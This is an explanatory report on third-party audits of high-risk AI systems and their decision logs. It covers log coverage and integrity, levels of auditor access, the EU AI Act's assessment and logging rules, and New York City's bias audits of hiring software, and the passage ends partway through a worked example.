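# Third-party auditing of high-risk AI systems and their decision logs

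## What a third-party audit and a decision log are

A third-party audit is an examination against stated criteria by a body that neither built nor operates the thing it examines and takes no orders from those who do. Accountants have long examined company books this way. Over the past decade, lawmakers and researchers have tried to apply the practice to high-risk AI systems, meaning systems whose errors can seriously harm people's health, safety or rights, such as software that ranks job applicants or steers a car. (EU law uses the term for its own list of classes.) Much of the evidence for such an audit comes from decision logs, which are automatic records of a system's inputs, outputs, actions and circumstances, made as it runs.

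Suppose a woman applies for a loan on her phone and is refused within seconds. The lender's software has read her application, fetched her credit report, calculated a score and compared it with a cut-off. She suspects unfair treatment, and the lender denies it. To settle the matter, an outsider first needs the rules that should have governed the decision. These are the lender's credit policy and the law, which in the United States bars lenders from considering sex or marital status. The outsider then needs to know which figures the software used, which version of the model was running, what score she got and whether any employee stepped in. The outsider also needs other applicants' files, because a lender can follow a policy that never mentions sex and still refuse women more often than equally creditworthy men, which her file alone can't show.

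The New York State Department of Financial Services investigated Goldman Sachs, the bank behind Apple's credit card, after customers accused it of offering women worse terms. According to the department's *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), officials read several thousand pages of records and ran a regression analysis, a statistical method for comparing similar applicants, on underwriting data for nearly 400,000 people. They also had the bank explain its decision on each person who had complained to the department, and compared the reasons with its credit policy. They found no unlawful discrimination but faulted the bank's customer service and transparency. The regression could expose a pattern across applicants but would probably have missed an error in a single file. The individual explanations could expose such an error but would probably have missed a wider pattern. Because the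 bank supplied them after the complaints, their value depended on the records behind them.

### Audits, evaluations, certificates and investigations

The standard vocabulary comes from ISO, the worldwide federation of national standards bodies, whose *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) sort audits by who conducts them. In a first-party audit, an organisation examines itself, as when a bank's compliance staff review its lending. In a second-party audit, someone with a stake in the organisation examines it, typically a customer, as when a bank checks the vendor that sells it scoring software. In a third-party audit, the examiner is an independent body, such as a regulator or a private certifier. An outside firm can be independent in this sense even though the lender it audits may well have chosen it and be paying it.

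ISO (2026) defines an audit as a "systematic, independent and documented process" for obtaining evidence and judging how far the auditee, the organisation under audit, fulfils the criteria. An audit needs criteria, which can come from a statute, a contract, an industry standard or the auditee's own policies. An evaluation can do without them. For example, a researcher can run the scoring model on 50,000 old loans and report how often it picked out the borrowers who later defaulted, without anyone setting the rate it must reach to pass.

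Usage is looser than these definitions suggest. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes auditing the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, uses "assessment" as the umbrella term and reserves "evaluation" for measuring and analysing. *AI System Evaluations* (2024), from NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, treats audits as one type of evaluation. A company that advertises an "external evaluation" could therefore mean an audit or only measurement and analysis. NTIA says an audit should at least be able to validate claims about a system's performance and limitations, and about the controls around it.

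A certificate is a statement, issued after an audit or test, that a product or organisation met the criteria. Outsiders can rely on it without reading the underlying report, but it can be no better than the criteria. The AFL-CIO Technology Institute, a trade-union body whose comments NTIA cites, complained that certificates generally show only that development followed guidelines, typically written by the developer or its industry. A certificate can also become outdated. If the lender retrains its model in March, a certificate from January describes a different model. Brundage and colleagues want certificates to lapse automatically after such changes.

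An incident investigation looks for the causes of something that has already happened. The Apple Card inquiry was one, since it began with complaints on Twitter in November 2019. The department that ran it also regularly examines New York-chartered banks for fair lending, and these examinations are much closer to audits. An investigator has to rely on whatever records the system kept, but an auditor who returns every year can demand better records for the next audit.

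### What a decision log has to hold

The simplest useful log records only that an event took place, such as "application 4417, declined, 14:02:07". An auditor can use it to count refusals and to prove that one occurred, but not to judge whether the refusal was proper.

To reconstruct the decision, an auditor must be able to follow the path from input to output, and how much that takes depends on how the system works. In July 2025, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office announced in *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025) that the lender Earnest Operations had settled allegations about its AI underwriting. The settlement does not prove what the software did. ABA Banking Journal's *Mass. AG reaches settlement with student loan firm for $2.5M* (2025) describes a three-stage algorithmic process with "knockout rules", a lending term for conditions that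 disqualify an application outright. For an auditor to reconstruct such a process, the log would have to show each stage's input data, the rule or model version applied, and the result passed to the next stage.

To re-run a decision, the auditor feeds the recorded inputs into the recorded version of the software and checks that it produces the same refusal. The lender must have kept the old model and a copy of the credit report from that day, because the credit bureau will have updated its file since. A match is good evidence that the recorded model produced the logged decision. The auditor can also raise the applicant's income slightly, or change her ZIP code, and see whether the decision changes.

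Re-running a system built on a language model often fails to reproduce the original run exactly, because the model's output is partly random and the system may use outside services that have since changed. In those cases, the log has to record the run as it happened. For an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks by operating other software, this record is the transcript, which contains the agent's instructions, written reasoning, tool calls and results.

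*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) distinguishes auditability from explainability. In the loan case, nobody may be able to explain in plain words why a large model gave the applicant 612 points, but an auditor with good records can still establish that the model then in use gave her that score, that the cut-off was 640 and that sex was not among the inputs. The paper lists weak logging among the main organisational obstacles to auditing AI, and the EU's AI Act now requires logging for high-risk systems.

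### Coverage and integrity

A log can be inadequate for an audit because it lacks coverage or because it lacks integrity, and these two problems are independent. Coverage is the share of relevant events recorded in the log, or in the part of it that the auditor receives. Integrity is the assurance that nobody has altered or invented the entries.

Suppose an invented lender applies a knockout rule before its scoring model, and logging starts only at the scoring stage. Every entry is genuine. The lender receives 5,000 applications from each of two groups:

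| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Refused by the knockout rule, not logged | 300 | 1,200 |
| Scored and logged | 4,700 | 3,800 |
| Approved | 2,820 | 2,280 |
| Approval rate in the log | 60% | 60% |
| Approval rate among all applicants | 56.4% | 45.6% |

The log covers 85 percent of decisions, but the whole difference in treatment is in the missing 15 percent, so an auditor working from the log alone would report equal treatment. She could detect the missing records only by comparing the log with a count from another source, such as the number of refusal letters the lender sent.

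Suppose the lender logs all 10,000 applications, and after a complaint an employee goes back and changes the recorded reason for 200 refusals from "ZIP code" to "insufficient income". The log still covers every application and its totals agree with the letters, but those 200 reasons are false. Engineers guard against this by chaining entries. Each entry carries a short code computed from the previous entry, so if someone changes an old entry, the codes after it no longer match. The employee could recompute those codes, so someone outside the lender should hold a copy of the latest one. Chaining makes later changes to the log detectable, but it can't supply an entry that the software never made or correct one that was wrong from the start.

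### How much of the system the auditor may see

An auditor may also want to examine the system itself. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several levels of access. With black-box access, the auditor can submit her own inputs, such as made-up loan applications, and see the answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the inner workings, such as the probabilities behind an answer. White-box access lets her train the model further and see all of it, including its weights (the numbers adjusted in training), its internal activity on a given input and its gradients (how the output would shift if an input or weight changed slightly). Outside-the-box access covers related material such as code, documentation, training data and the company's own test results. Authors define these levels differently; Brundage and colleagues,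 for instance, place training data under white-box access and a sampling of internal logs under grey-box. Access to a live system doesn't replace a log, because testing the system today doesn't show how it treated real applicants last year.

Casper and colleagues wrote when outside auditors of the leading models mostly had black-box access, and debate over whether that access is enough usually starts from their paper. They mainly argue that because nobody can try every possible input, a finite set of queries can show that a failure exists but can't, without further assumptions, show that none does. The result also depends on which queries the auditor chooses. A system may pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its underlying reasoning remains biased, and a developer who knows the tests can correct those answers without fixing the flaw. Asking the system to explain its answers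 doesn't help much, because language models' explanations tend not to match how the models reached their answers.

With deeper access, an auditor can use gradients to calculate inputs likely to break the model instead of searching for them, and further training can bring back a harmful ability that the developer had only suppressed. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might pander to its users' politics. A black-box auditor can only collect conversations and look for pandering, while a white-box auditor can check whether the model's internal activity contains any trace of the user's politics. If it doesn't, she has much stronger evidence that the model won't pander in this way.

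Companies worry that deeper access would leak trade secrets or the model itself. To reduce that risk, Casper and colleagues propose secure on-site rooms, confidentiality duties like those of financial auditors, and interfaces that run the auditor's analyses on the company's own servers. They concede that how to design such interfaces is an open research problem.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit. Black-box tests work on any kind of model, are easy to repeat and avoid some of the risks of stronger access. The paper also says their results are guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice. That seems too strong, because it assumes that the auditor is querying the same system customers use and that nobody has tuned it to her questions. Still, a minimum can be insufficient, so the two papers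 conflict less than they first appear to. How much access matters probably depends on the system. An auditor can learn most of the behaviour of a scoring formula with a dozen inputs by querying it enough times, but she can't do this for a model that accepts any text. Casper and colleagues based their argument on a survey of techniques, and researchers have since measured the effect of access directly.

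### Four questions to put to any audit

Audits of automated systems differ so much in law and method that comparing them requires asking the same questions of each: who conducts the audit and who pays for it, what the log contains, how the system's speed and volume affect the audit, and how anyone knows the audit was right.

An auditor who depends on the auditee's fees has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues call for disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods when people move between auditors and developers, and payment arrangements that reduce this dependence. NTIA reports a related concern about "audit-washing", the use of weak criteria to make a system look better than it is.

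The questions about the log are whether an outsider can reconstruct or re-run a decision and who selected the records the auditor received. The hardest version of this is confirming that the company has left out nothing that matters, which Brundage and colleagues call the completeness problem.

Auditors have to sample because there are too many decisions to check them all. A draft of the current standard, ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2025), advises that evidence should generally be based on samples, since an audit has limited time and resources. Sampling works well for finding common faults but can easily miss rare ones. If one decision in 10,000 is improper, an auditor who checks 500 at random has about a 5 percent chance of finding even one, and would have to check roughly 30,000 for a 95 percent chance. The software may also change before the audit is finished, and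 Brundage and colleagues warn that findings can become misleading within days or weeks.

One partial indication of an audit's reliability is its assurance level, a stated grade of how much confidence the conclusion deserves. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels, from audits that rely heavily on what the company provides to audits that could rule out serious deception, and they consider the top two not yet feasible. Agreement between auditors who work separately is another partial indication, but two auditors can agree because both missed the same thing.

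The more direct measures are the detection rate, the share of real faults that an auditor finds, and the false-flag rate, the share of sound items that she reports as faulty. Neither means much alone, since an auditor who flags everything detects every fault. Suppose 20 of 1,000 loan decisions were improper, and an auditor reports 15 of those along with 49 of the 980 sound ones. Her detection rate is 75 percent and her false-flag rate only 5 percent, yet more than three-quarters of the decisions she reports were sound. Calculating either rate requires knowing which items are faulty. Nobody knows this in an ordinary audit, so some researchers plant faults in a system and count how many the auditors find.

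## Outside assessment and logging under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, provides for outside assessors and requires high-risk systems to keep logs, but it mostly does not have the assessors review those logs. The assessors examine only some high-risk systems, and they do so before sale, when a system hasn't yet made any real decisions. Once a system is in use, the companies that sell or operate it keep the logs, and public authorities can ask to see them.

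The European Union amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law firm Osborne Clarke shows the old and new wording together in its marked-up copy, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

### How a system becomes high-risk

Article 6 sets out two ways an AI system can be classed as high-risk. The first depends on Annex I, a list of EU product laws covering goods such as medical devices, lifts and toys. An AI system is high-risk if it is one of these products, or a safety component of one, and the product law requires an outside assessment before sale. The Omnibus limited what counts as a safety component. Software that decides when a lift's doors may close counts, but software that predicts busy hours to shorten the wait doesn't, because its failure endangers nobody.

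The second route is Annex III, a list of uses. It covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Software that screens job applications falls under employment, and the loan software in the earlier example would fall under essential services.

Under the Act, a system's provider is the company that develops it and markets it under its own name. A provider can exempt an Annex III system from the high-risk rules by concluding that it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must document its reasoning and register the system, but no outsider has to approve the exemption. Systems that profile people don't qualify, so a tool that scores job candidates stays high-risk. A provider could probably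 exempt a tool that only copies CVs into a standard format, which would also remove the duty to log, even though someone could lose an interview if the tool dropped a page.

### Who assesses the system

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must show that the system meets the Act's requirements on risk management, data, documentation, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and security. Article 43 specifies who carries out this conformity assessment. In some cases it must be a notified body, an assessor that a member state has designated.

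| System | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Annex III uses other than biometrics, such as hiring, credit and education | The provider |
| Biometric systems, if the provider has fully applied the relevant standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
| Biometric systems, if standards are missing or the provider has not fully applied them | A notified body |
| Products in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices, lifts and toys | The assessor that the product law requires, which is sometimes the manufacturer |

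Most Annex III systems go through "internal control", the procedure in Annex VI, which is a first-party audit in ISO's terms. The provider checks its own quality management system, compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and confirms that its design process and its plans for monitoring the system after sale match that documentation.

The rules for biometrics cover systems that identify people at a distance, sort them into categories by their biometric data or infer their emotions. They depend on harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request, and on common specifications, which the Commission can issue as a substitute. A notified body is mandatory in four situations:

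- Neither harmonised standards nor common specifications are available.
- The provider has ignored the standard or applied only part of it.
- Common specifications exist in place of a missing standard, and the provider hasn't applied them.
- The Commission has published a standard with a restriction. The notified body then has to assess only the restricted part.

Oddly, finishing the standards will reduce outside assessment. Every biometric system must be assessed by a notified body while neither standards nor specifications exist. Once either exists, a provider that follows it in full can assess its own system.

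If police, immigration or asylum authorities or an EU institution will use the biometric system, the market surveillance authority, the public regulator of products already on sale, takes the notified body's place. For EU institutions, this is the European Data Protection Supervisor. On a literal reading, the substitution applies only within the notified-body procedure, so a provider that has fully applied the standards could apparently still assess a police face-recognition system itself.

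For regulated products, the AI is assessed as part of the assessment that the product law already requires. Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they have followed harmonised standards. For a product containing high-risk AI, the manufacturer keeps this option only if it has also applied standards or common specifications that cover all the Act's requirements for the AI. The Omnibus clarifies that adding an AI safety component doesn't by itself oblige a manufacturer to use an outside assessor.

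Notified bodies must be independent of the provider, its competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system, and they can't take on consultancy work that would compromise that independence. But the provider normally chooses and pays the notified body, which creates the incentive for leniency described earlier. Some rules reduce the risk of leniency. A notified body that refuses or withdraws a certificate must tell the other notified bodies, so a provider can't apply to another one without it knowing about that decision. The national authority that designated a notified body can also withdraw the designation if the body is careless.

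The Omnibus created a partial alternative for systems that the AI Office supervises. This office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models, now also supervises many systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Where such a system needs an outside assessment, the Commission must entrust the work to a notified body, which acts on the Commission's behalf. The provider still pays the notified body directly, but the Commission can take the work away if the body does it badly. That power probably weakens the body's incentive to please the provider more than a general duty of independence does.

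### What a notified body can examine

Under Annex VII, the notified body examines the provider's quality management system and the technical documentation for the AI system being assessed. The quality management system consists of the provider's written procedures for matters such as design, testing, data handling and record-keeping. The technical documentation describes how the provider built and tested the AI system and how it performs.

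A notified body gets access to a high-risk AI system in steps. Where relevant, and as far as its task requires, it gets full access to the training, validation and testing data, remotely if necessary. It can demand further evidence or tests, and it must run adequate tests itself if the provider's tests don't satisfy it. It can see the trained model, including its parameters, only after it has exhausted all other reasonable means and made a reasoned request. In Casper and colleagues' terms, a notified body starts with outside-the-box access and gets white-box access as a last resort. This is much more than a black-box auditor gets, but the order is awkward because the assessor may have no reason to request the model's internals when a fault is visible only there.

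After issuing a certificate, the notified body periodically audits the provider's quality management system. It can visit the places where the provider designs and tests its systems, and run further tests. The provider must share all necessary information. This could include the logs of systems in use, but Annex VII doesn't mention them, so the notified body would have to argue that they are necessary.

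A certificate for an Annex III system lasts up to four years and one for an Annex I product up to five, and the notified body can renew either after a reassessment. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment before the certificate expires. A modification is substantial if the provider didn't plan for it in the original assessment and it affects compliance, or if it alters the system's intended purpose. If a system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider described in advance aren't substantial modifications. Brundage and colleagues similarly propose that certificates lapse automatically after relevant changes, but under the Act the provider is the first to judge whether retraining a model is a substantial modification.

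For products that remain in Section A of Annex I, the Omnibus kept the notified body's rights to data, tests and models from the earlier version of Article 43(3). It also added the provisions on quality management systems and periodic audits, so a notified body examining an AI medical device has, if anything, gained powers.

Machinery is different because the Omnibus moved it to Section B of Annex I, alongside aviation and cars. Most of the Act doesn't apply directly to products in that section. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into machinery law by 2 August 2028, including rules on logging and how long providers must keep logs. The list of provisions it must carry over doesn't include Article 43 or Annex VII. Unless the Commission adds them, an assessor of an AI-controlled machine will have only the access that machinery law provides.

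The Commission could also narrow the logging duty for Section A products. By 2 August 2027, it must specify where product laws already give equal or better protection, so that particular duties under the Act can cease to apply. It may limit duties including logging, providers' retention of logs and authorities' access to them, but not those in Article 43, and only if overall protection doesn't fall.

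### When the rules apply

The high-risk requirements were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 and to Annex I products a year later. The Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. In the Omnibus's explanatory recitals, the European Union attributed the delay to late standards and to member states that had been slow to set up authorities and assessment frameworks.

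Systems already on sale when the rules start don't have to comply until their design changes significantly. Whether a system qualifies depends on when the first unit of its type and model was sold, so a vendor that sells one copy of a CV screener in November 2027 can continue selling that design without the required logging. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

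Designation of notified bodies is probably at an early stage. National authorities must use a list of codes to show which kinds of AI each body is competent to assess, and that list took effect only on 27 July 2026. It has one code for each product law in Section A, three for biometrics and eight for underlying technologies, including one for emerging types such as AI agents. To avoid a bottleneck, the Omnibus lets notified bodies that already work under the product laws assess AI in those products if national authorities have checked their independence and competence. These bodies must apply for designation under the Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the rules for those products take effect.

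### What Article 12 requires in a log

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime. This first paragraph concerns the system's capabilities and doesn't define an event. "Lifetime" refers to how long the system must be able to log, not how long anyone must keep the entries.

The second paragraph requires enough traceability for the system's intended purpose and lists three uses that the recorded events must serve:

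- identifying situations in which the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, or may undergo a substantial modification;
- helping the provider monitor the system after sale;
- helping the deployer, the organisation using the system, monitor its operation.

Article 12's list of purposes for logging doesn't include reconstructing a decision about one person or supporting an outside audit. Many of the records kept for the listed purposes would also serve these two, but a provider can argue that weekly error totals are enough to monitor performance. Article 12 also doesn't require the log to be tamper-evident.

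The third paragraph names specific fields for only one group of systems, those used for remote biometric identification. Their logs must contain at least:

- the start and end date and time of each use;
- the reference database against which the system checked the input;
- the input data that led to a match;
- the identity of the people who verified the result.

Suppose a camera system at a railway station compares 50,000 faces with a watchlist in one day and reports 20 matches. An auditor with the minimum log can look at the 20 images and judge how many of the matches were wrong. The log contains nothing about the other 49,980 faces, not even their number, so she can't tell how many people on the watchlist the system missed or calculate how often it misidentifies a passer-by. There is a good reason to leave those faces out, because an archive of everyone who used the station would itself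 be a serious intrusion on privacy.

The last field depends on Article 14, which requires at least two competent people to confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this check as disproportionate for police, border, migration and asylum authorities. In those cases, there may be no verifiers to record in the log, although a wrong match could lead to an arrest.

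Two draft standards are meant to add detail. ISO and its electrotechnical counterpart, the IEC, put *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (ISO/IEC 24970, 2025) to a vote from 18 November 2025 to 10 February 2026. It concerns event logging in AI systems generally, and the text may still change, according to its cover. ISO is processing it in parallel with CEN, a European standards body, so that the same text can become a European standard. The other, prEN 18229-1, is a European draft that covers logging together with transparency and human oversight. Neither creates a legal presumption that a provider has complied until the Commission publishes a reference to the finished standard in the EU's Official Journal.

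### How long logs last and who may see them

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26(6) places the same duty on deployers. Both duties cover only logs under the company's control, and both apply unless other EU or national law, especially on data protection, provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep their logs with the records that financial law already requires. Providers must keep technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on sale, according to Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act. An investigator who examines a system eight years after it goes on sale could therefore still read how the provider designed it but might find no record of its decisions.

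The six-month minimum is also too short for yearly audits. Suppose software screens 1,000 job applications a month and the employer deletes each entry after six months. An auditor who arrives on 31 December to review the year finds only the 6,000 or so entries from July to December. If a faulty version of the model ran from 1 February to 15 April, all of its entries are gone. If the auditor then spends three months negotiating access while the deletions continue, only about 3,000 of the year's 12,000 entries remain. To make a full year auditable, the employer would have to keep entries for twelve months plus the time the audit takes. An authority could argue that the "purpose" of hiring software already requires this, but six months is the only specific period in Articles 19 and 26(6).

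Under Article 21, a market surveillance authority or the authority that oversees notified bodies can obtain logs from the provider by making a reasoned request. Deployers have a more general duty to cooperate. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can obtain records kept under the Act through the market surveillance authority, which must ask the company for them where necessary. None of these provisions gives a rejected applicant, or an auditor she hires, access.

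The AI Office has stronger powers over the systems it supervises. It has the authority to order access to a system and explanations of it, appoint independent auditors, and make a company retain whatever data the Office needs to judge compliance. A retention order can stop further deletion but can't recover log entries that have already been lost.

### One hiring decision, field by field

Suppose a woman applies for a job as a warehouse supervisor in February 2028, and the employer's software rejects her. The table shows a log entry that would let an auditor check the decision. Article 12 doesn't list any fields for hiring software, so the last column compares the entry with the minimum fields for remote biometric identification.

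| Field | Example entry | What an auditor can't establish without it | Named for remote biometric identification? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Text of the CV as the software read it | Whether the software read the CV correctly and would reject it again | Only for matches |
| Model version | Ranker 4.2 | Whether this was the model that the provider had assessed | No |
| Settings | Two years' experience required; penalty for career gaps | Whether the vendor's model or the employer's choices caused the rejection | Only the reference database |
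| Score | 61 | How the software ranked her against other applicants | No |
| Threshold | 65 | Whether every applicant faced the same cut-off | No |
| Time | 3 February 2028, 09:14:07 | Which version and settings should have applied | Start and end of each use |
| Human action | Recruiter 17 confirmed the rejection after four seconds | Whether anyone really reviewed the decision | Only who verified the result |
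| Later outcome | Complaint upheld on 2 March; applicant interviewed | Whether the decision turned out to be a mistake | No |

A missing field can lead an auditor to report a fault that doesn't exist. Suppose the employer raised the threshold from 60 to 65 on 1 February. A man who scored 61 in January got an interview, and a woman who scored 61 in February didn't. Without a record of the threshold, this looks like unequal treatment, but with that record the auditor can see that the employer changed the rule for everyone, and she can ask why.

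Article 12 may imply some of these fields. It would be hard to identify a substantial modification from a log that doesn't record the model version, or to notice a risk of discrimination from one that doesn't record scores or decisions, so a regulator could reasonably insist on these records. A provider could more easily leave out settings and human actions, particularly if the employer's own software stores them.

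The later outcome is the hardest to obtain because it usually appears months afterwards in another system. It is also incomplete, since an employer can see how well its hires perform but almost never learns how the people it rejected would have done. Even a perfect log would therefore show more about whether the software followed its rules than about whether those rules picked the best candidates.

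### The conflict with data protection

A log with all eight fields would also contain rejected applicants' career histories, and some CVs reveal illnesses, religion or union membership. EU data protection law requires companies to collect only the personal data they need and to delete it when they no longer need it. Because that law takes precedence over Articles 19 and 26(6), a company could have grounds to delete some entries before six months have passed.

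Testing for bias makes the problem worse, because an auditor can't compare ethnic groups without knowing who belongs to which. One legal basis for using such sensitive data to detect bias covered only providers of high-risk systems until the Omnibus extended it to deployers and to providers of other AI. Providers and deployers may use the data only where strictly necessary and where other data, including synthetic data, wouldn't work. They must delete it once they have corrected the bias, and may not give any other party access to it. An outside auditor would therefore need another legal basis to receive the data, or would have to let the company run her analysis and trust the figures it sends back.

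Splitting the log would ease the conflict. The employer could keep the score, threshold, settings, model version, time and human action for longer under a pseudonym. It could delete the CV early and keep only a hash, a short code computed from the file. If the applicant complained a year later, she could supply her own copy of the CV. A matching hash would show that the file was the same, and an auditor could re-run the decision if the provider had kept the model. This would work for individual complaints but not for re-running thousands of past decisions, and the employer would still need a lawful reason to keep the pseudonymous records.

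### Should providers assess themselves?

The practical argument for self-assessment is that there are too few outside assessors. Annex III covers areas including hiring, credit and education, and member states have been slow even to set up the system for designating notified bodies. If all these products needed outside certificates, many would be delayed, and the fees would burden small companies most. The counterargument is that the law contributes to the shortage, since few firms will train specialists to assess hiring software when Article 43 never requires anyone to hire them. Lawmakers could phase in the requirement, starting with the most widely used systems, and scale the fees to company size. This would still take years, so the shortage is a good argument for delaying the requirement but a weaker one for a permanent exemption.

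The main argument against self-assessment is the conflict of interest. A provider that finds a serious fault in its hiring software has to postpone sales, and if it interprets a vague requirement in its own favour, nobody else has to check that interpretation before launch. Defenders reply that the provider must sign a declaration taking responsibility for compliance, must keep the documentation for ten years, and can be fined if an authority finds a breach. They can add that an outside assessor whom the provider chooses and pays also has a conflict of interest. This reply has some force for faults that appear in the documentation, but less for faults that appear only in use, because an authority must know enough to make a reasoned request for the logs before the company deletes them.

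Article 43(6) allows the Commission to extend the notified-body procedure to the other Annex III uses without new legislation, after considering whether notified bodies have the capacity and how well internal control has prevented harm. Much of the evidence about internal control will be in logs that companies are allowed to delete after six months.

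## Bias audits of hiring software in New York City

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of hiring software can assess its own product. New York City has required an outside audit since July 2023, when it began enforcing Local Law 144. An employer may use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has tested them for racial and gender bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results. Candidates must also get ten business days' notice (Thrift, 2026, *The NYC Local Law 144 Bias Audit Just Got Real*).

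The audit is much narrower than an EU conformity assessment. It consists of statistics on how people of different sexes, races and ethnicities fared, so an auditor can complete it without examining the software. It does not cover age or disability.

### Which tools the law covers

The law applies to software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to produce a simplified output, such as a score or ranking, and that substantially assists or replaces human discretion. It excludes tools such as calculators, spreadsheets and junk-mail filters, as Mufson, Moss and Lamm (2023), in *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers*, point out. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, limited "substantially assist or replace" to three situations:

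- The employer relies on the output alone.
- The employer gives the output more weight than any other criterion.
- The employer uses the output to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgement.

Suppose two employers license the same CV-ranking program. The first needs an audit because it gives the software's score more weight in its decisions (40 percent) than the interview or work experience (30 percent each). The second weights all three equally, so it doesn't need one. An applicant rejected by both can't see the weights, and the law provides no formal way to challenge an employer's view that its tool is exempt.

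The duties fall on employers, although most license their tools from vendors. Wright, Muenster and colleagues explain in *Null Compliance* (2024) that the city can regulate employers within its jurisdiction but not developers based elsewhere. As a result, employers and their auditors typically lack direct access to the vendor's system and training data.

### Who audits and what they publish

The employer hires the auditor. According to JD Supra's *NYC Publishes Final Rule for AEDT Law and Identifies New Enforcement Date*, DCWP's rules disqualify an auditor who uses, develops or distributes the tool, has an employment relationship with an employer that seeks to use it, or has a direct or material indirect financial interest in its use. The rules don't seem to exclude an auditor who depends on the same client's fees every year, so auditors still have an incentive to be lenient.

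The market for these audits is small. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, a total of 44 reports by 11 auditors. Three of the auditors had written more than half of the reports. One auditor stated whether each tool had "passed" its standards, and the researchers found no published report in which that auditor had failed a tool.

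The published summary must give the number of applicants in each category, the rate at which each group advanced and the impact ratios. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) added a requirement to report the number of people the auditor left out because their sex or race was unknown. The employer must also disclose when it began using the tool, but Gerchick and colleagues couldn't find that date in 86 percent of the audits. The summaries also often lacked a version number, so readers couldn't tell whether the figures changed from one year to the next because of different applicants or different software.

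### The impact ratio

An impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a job, and the software advances 400 of the men and 300 of the women. The men's rate is 40 percent and the women's is 30 percent, so the women's impact ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.40, or 0.75. The men's ratio is 1 because their rate is the highest.

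Under the long-standing "four-fifths rule", US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a practice harms a group, though such a ratio doesn't prove illegal discrimination. The software in the example would have to advance 320 women to reach 0.8.

Local Law 144 doesn't set a minimum impact ratio. An employer with a ratio of 0.75, or even 0.2, can comply by publishing it. According to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*, city guidance confirms that employers don't have to act on an audit's results, although other discrimination laws still apply.

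For tools that score applicants without selecting any, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median for the whole sample, then compares those shares. Gerchick and colleagues object that employers set their own cut-offs, which may be far from the median. Suppose 500 of 1,000 men and 500 of 1,000 women score above the median, so the published ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 200 scorers, and 140 of them are men, the women's ratio at that cut-off is 60 ÷ 140, or 0.43.

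An auditor can compute the ratio from a million decisions as easily as from a thousand, with no need to sample. But the ratio, like the regression in the Apple Card inquiry, would not reveal an error in a single file.

Auditors have applied even this simple formula inconsistently. Of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues examined, 54 percent contained at least one ratio above 1, which is impossible if the comparison group is the one with the highest rate. This generally happened because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison.

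### Where the figures come from

Auditors normally work from historical data, which employers collect while using the tool. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that the city's rules largely let auditors decide how to access the algorithm and what evidence to collect. The rules also let an audit exclude some historical data, such as particular time periods, if the summary discloses the exclusion. An auditor who receives only a spreadsheet of totals can check the arithmetic but not whether the totals are complete. According to Gerchick and colleagues, many auditors interviewed for a 2024 study by Groves and colleagues described serious trouble getting the data they thought they needed.

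An employer can also rely on an audit that pools data from several users of the same tool, provided it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. Suppose ten employers use one program, and Employer A has configured it in a way that disadvantages women:

| | Men advanced | Women advanced | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 0.50 |
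| Nine other employers | 3,600 of 9,000 (40%) | 3,600 of 9,000 (40%) | 1.00 |
| Pooled audit | 4,000 of 10,000 (40%) | 3,800 of 10,000 (38%) | 0.95 |

All ten employers can publish the pooled ratio of 0.95, so a woman applying to Employer A would see a reassuring figure even though the software advances women there at half the rate of men. Pooling is legitimate for an employer with 30 applicants a year, which is too few for meaningful statistics, but Employer A has 2,000 and the rules still don't require it to publish its own ratio. Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of a report's data came from the employer that had posted it.

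Many applicants also decline to state their sex or race. Of the audits in the same study, 83 percent lacked this information for some applicants, and in several the unknowns far outnumbered the rest. The researchers calculated how much this could matter by assuming that everyone in the unknown category belonged to one group, and then that the tool had advanced either none or all of them. Suppose 500 more people apply in the first example without stating their sex:

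- If all 500 are women and none advance, the women's rate is 300 ÷ 1,500, or 20 percent. Their impact ratio is 0.50.
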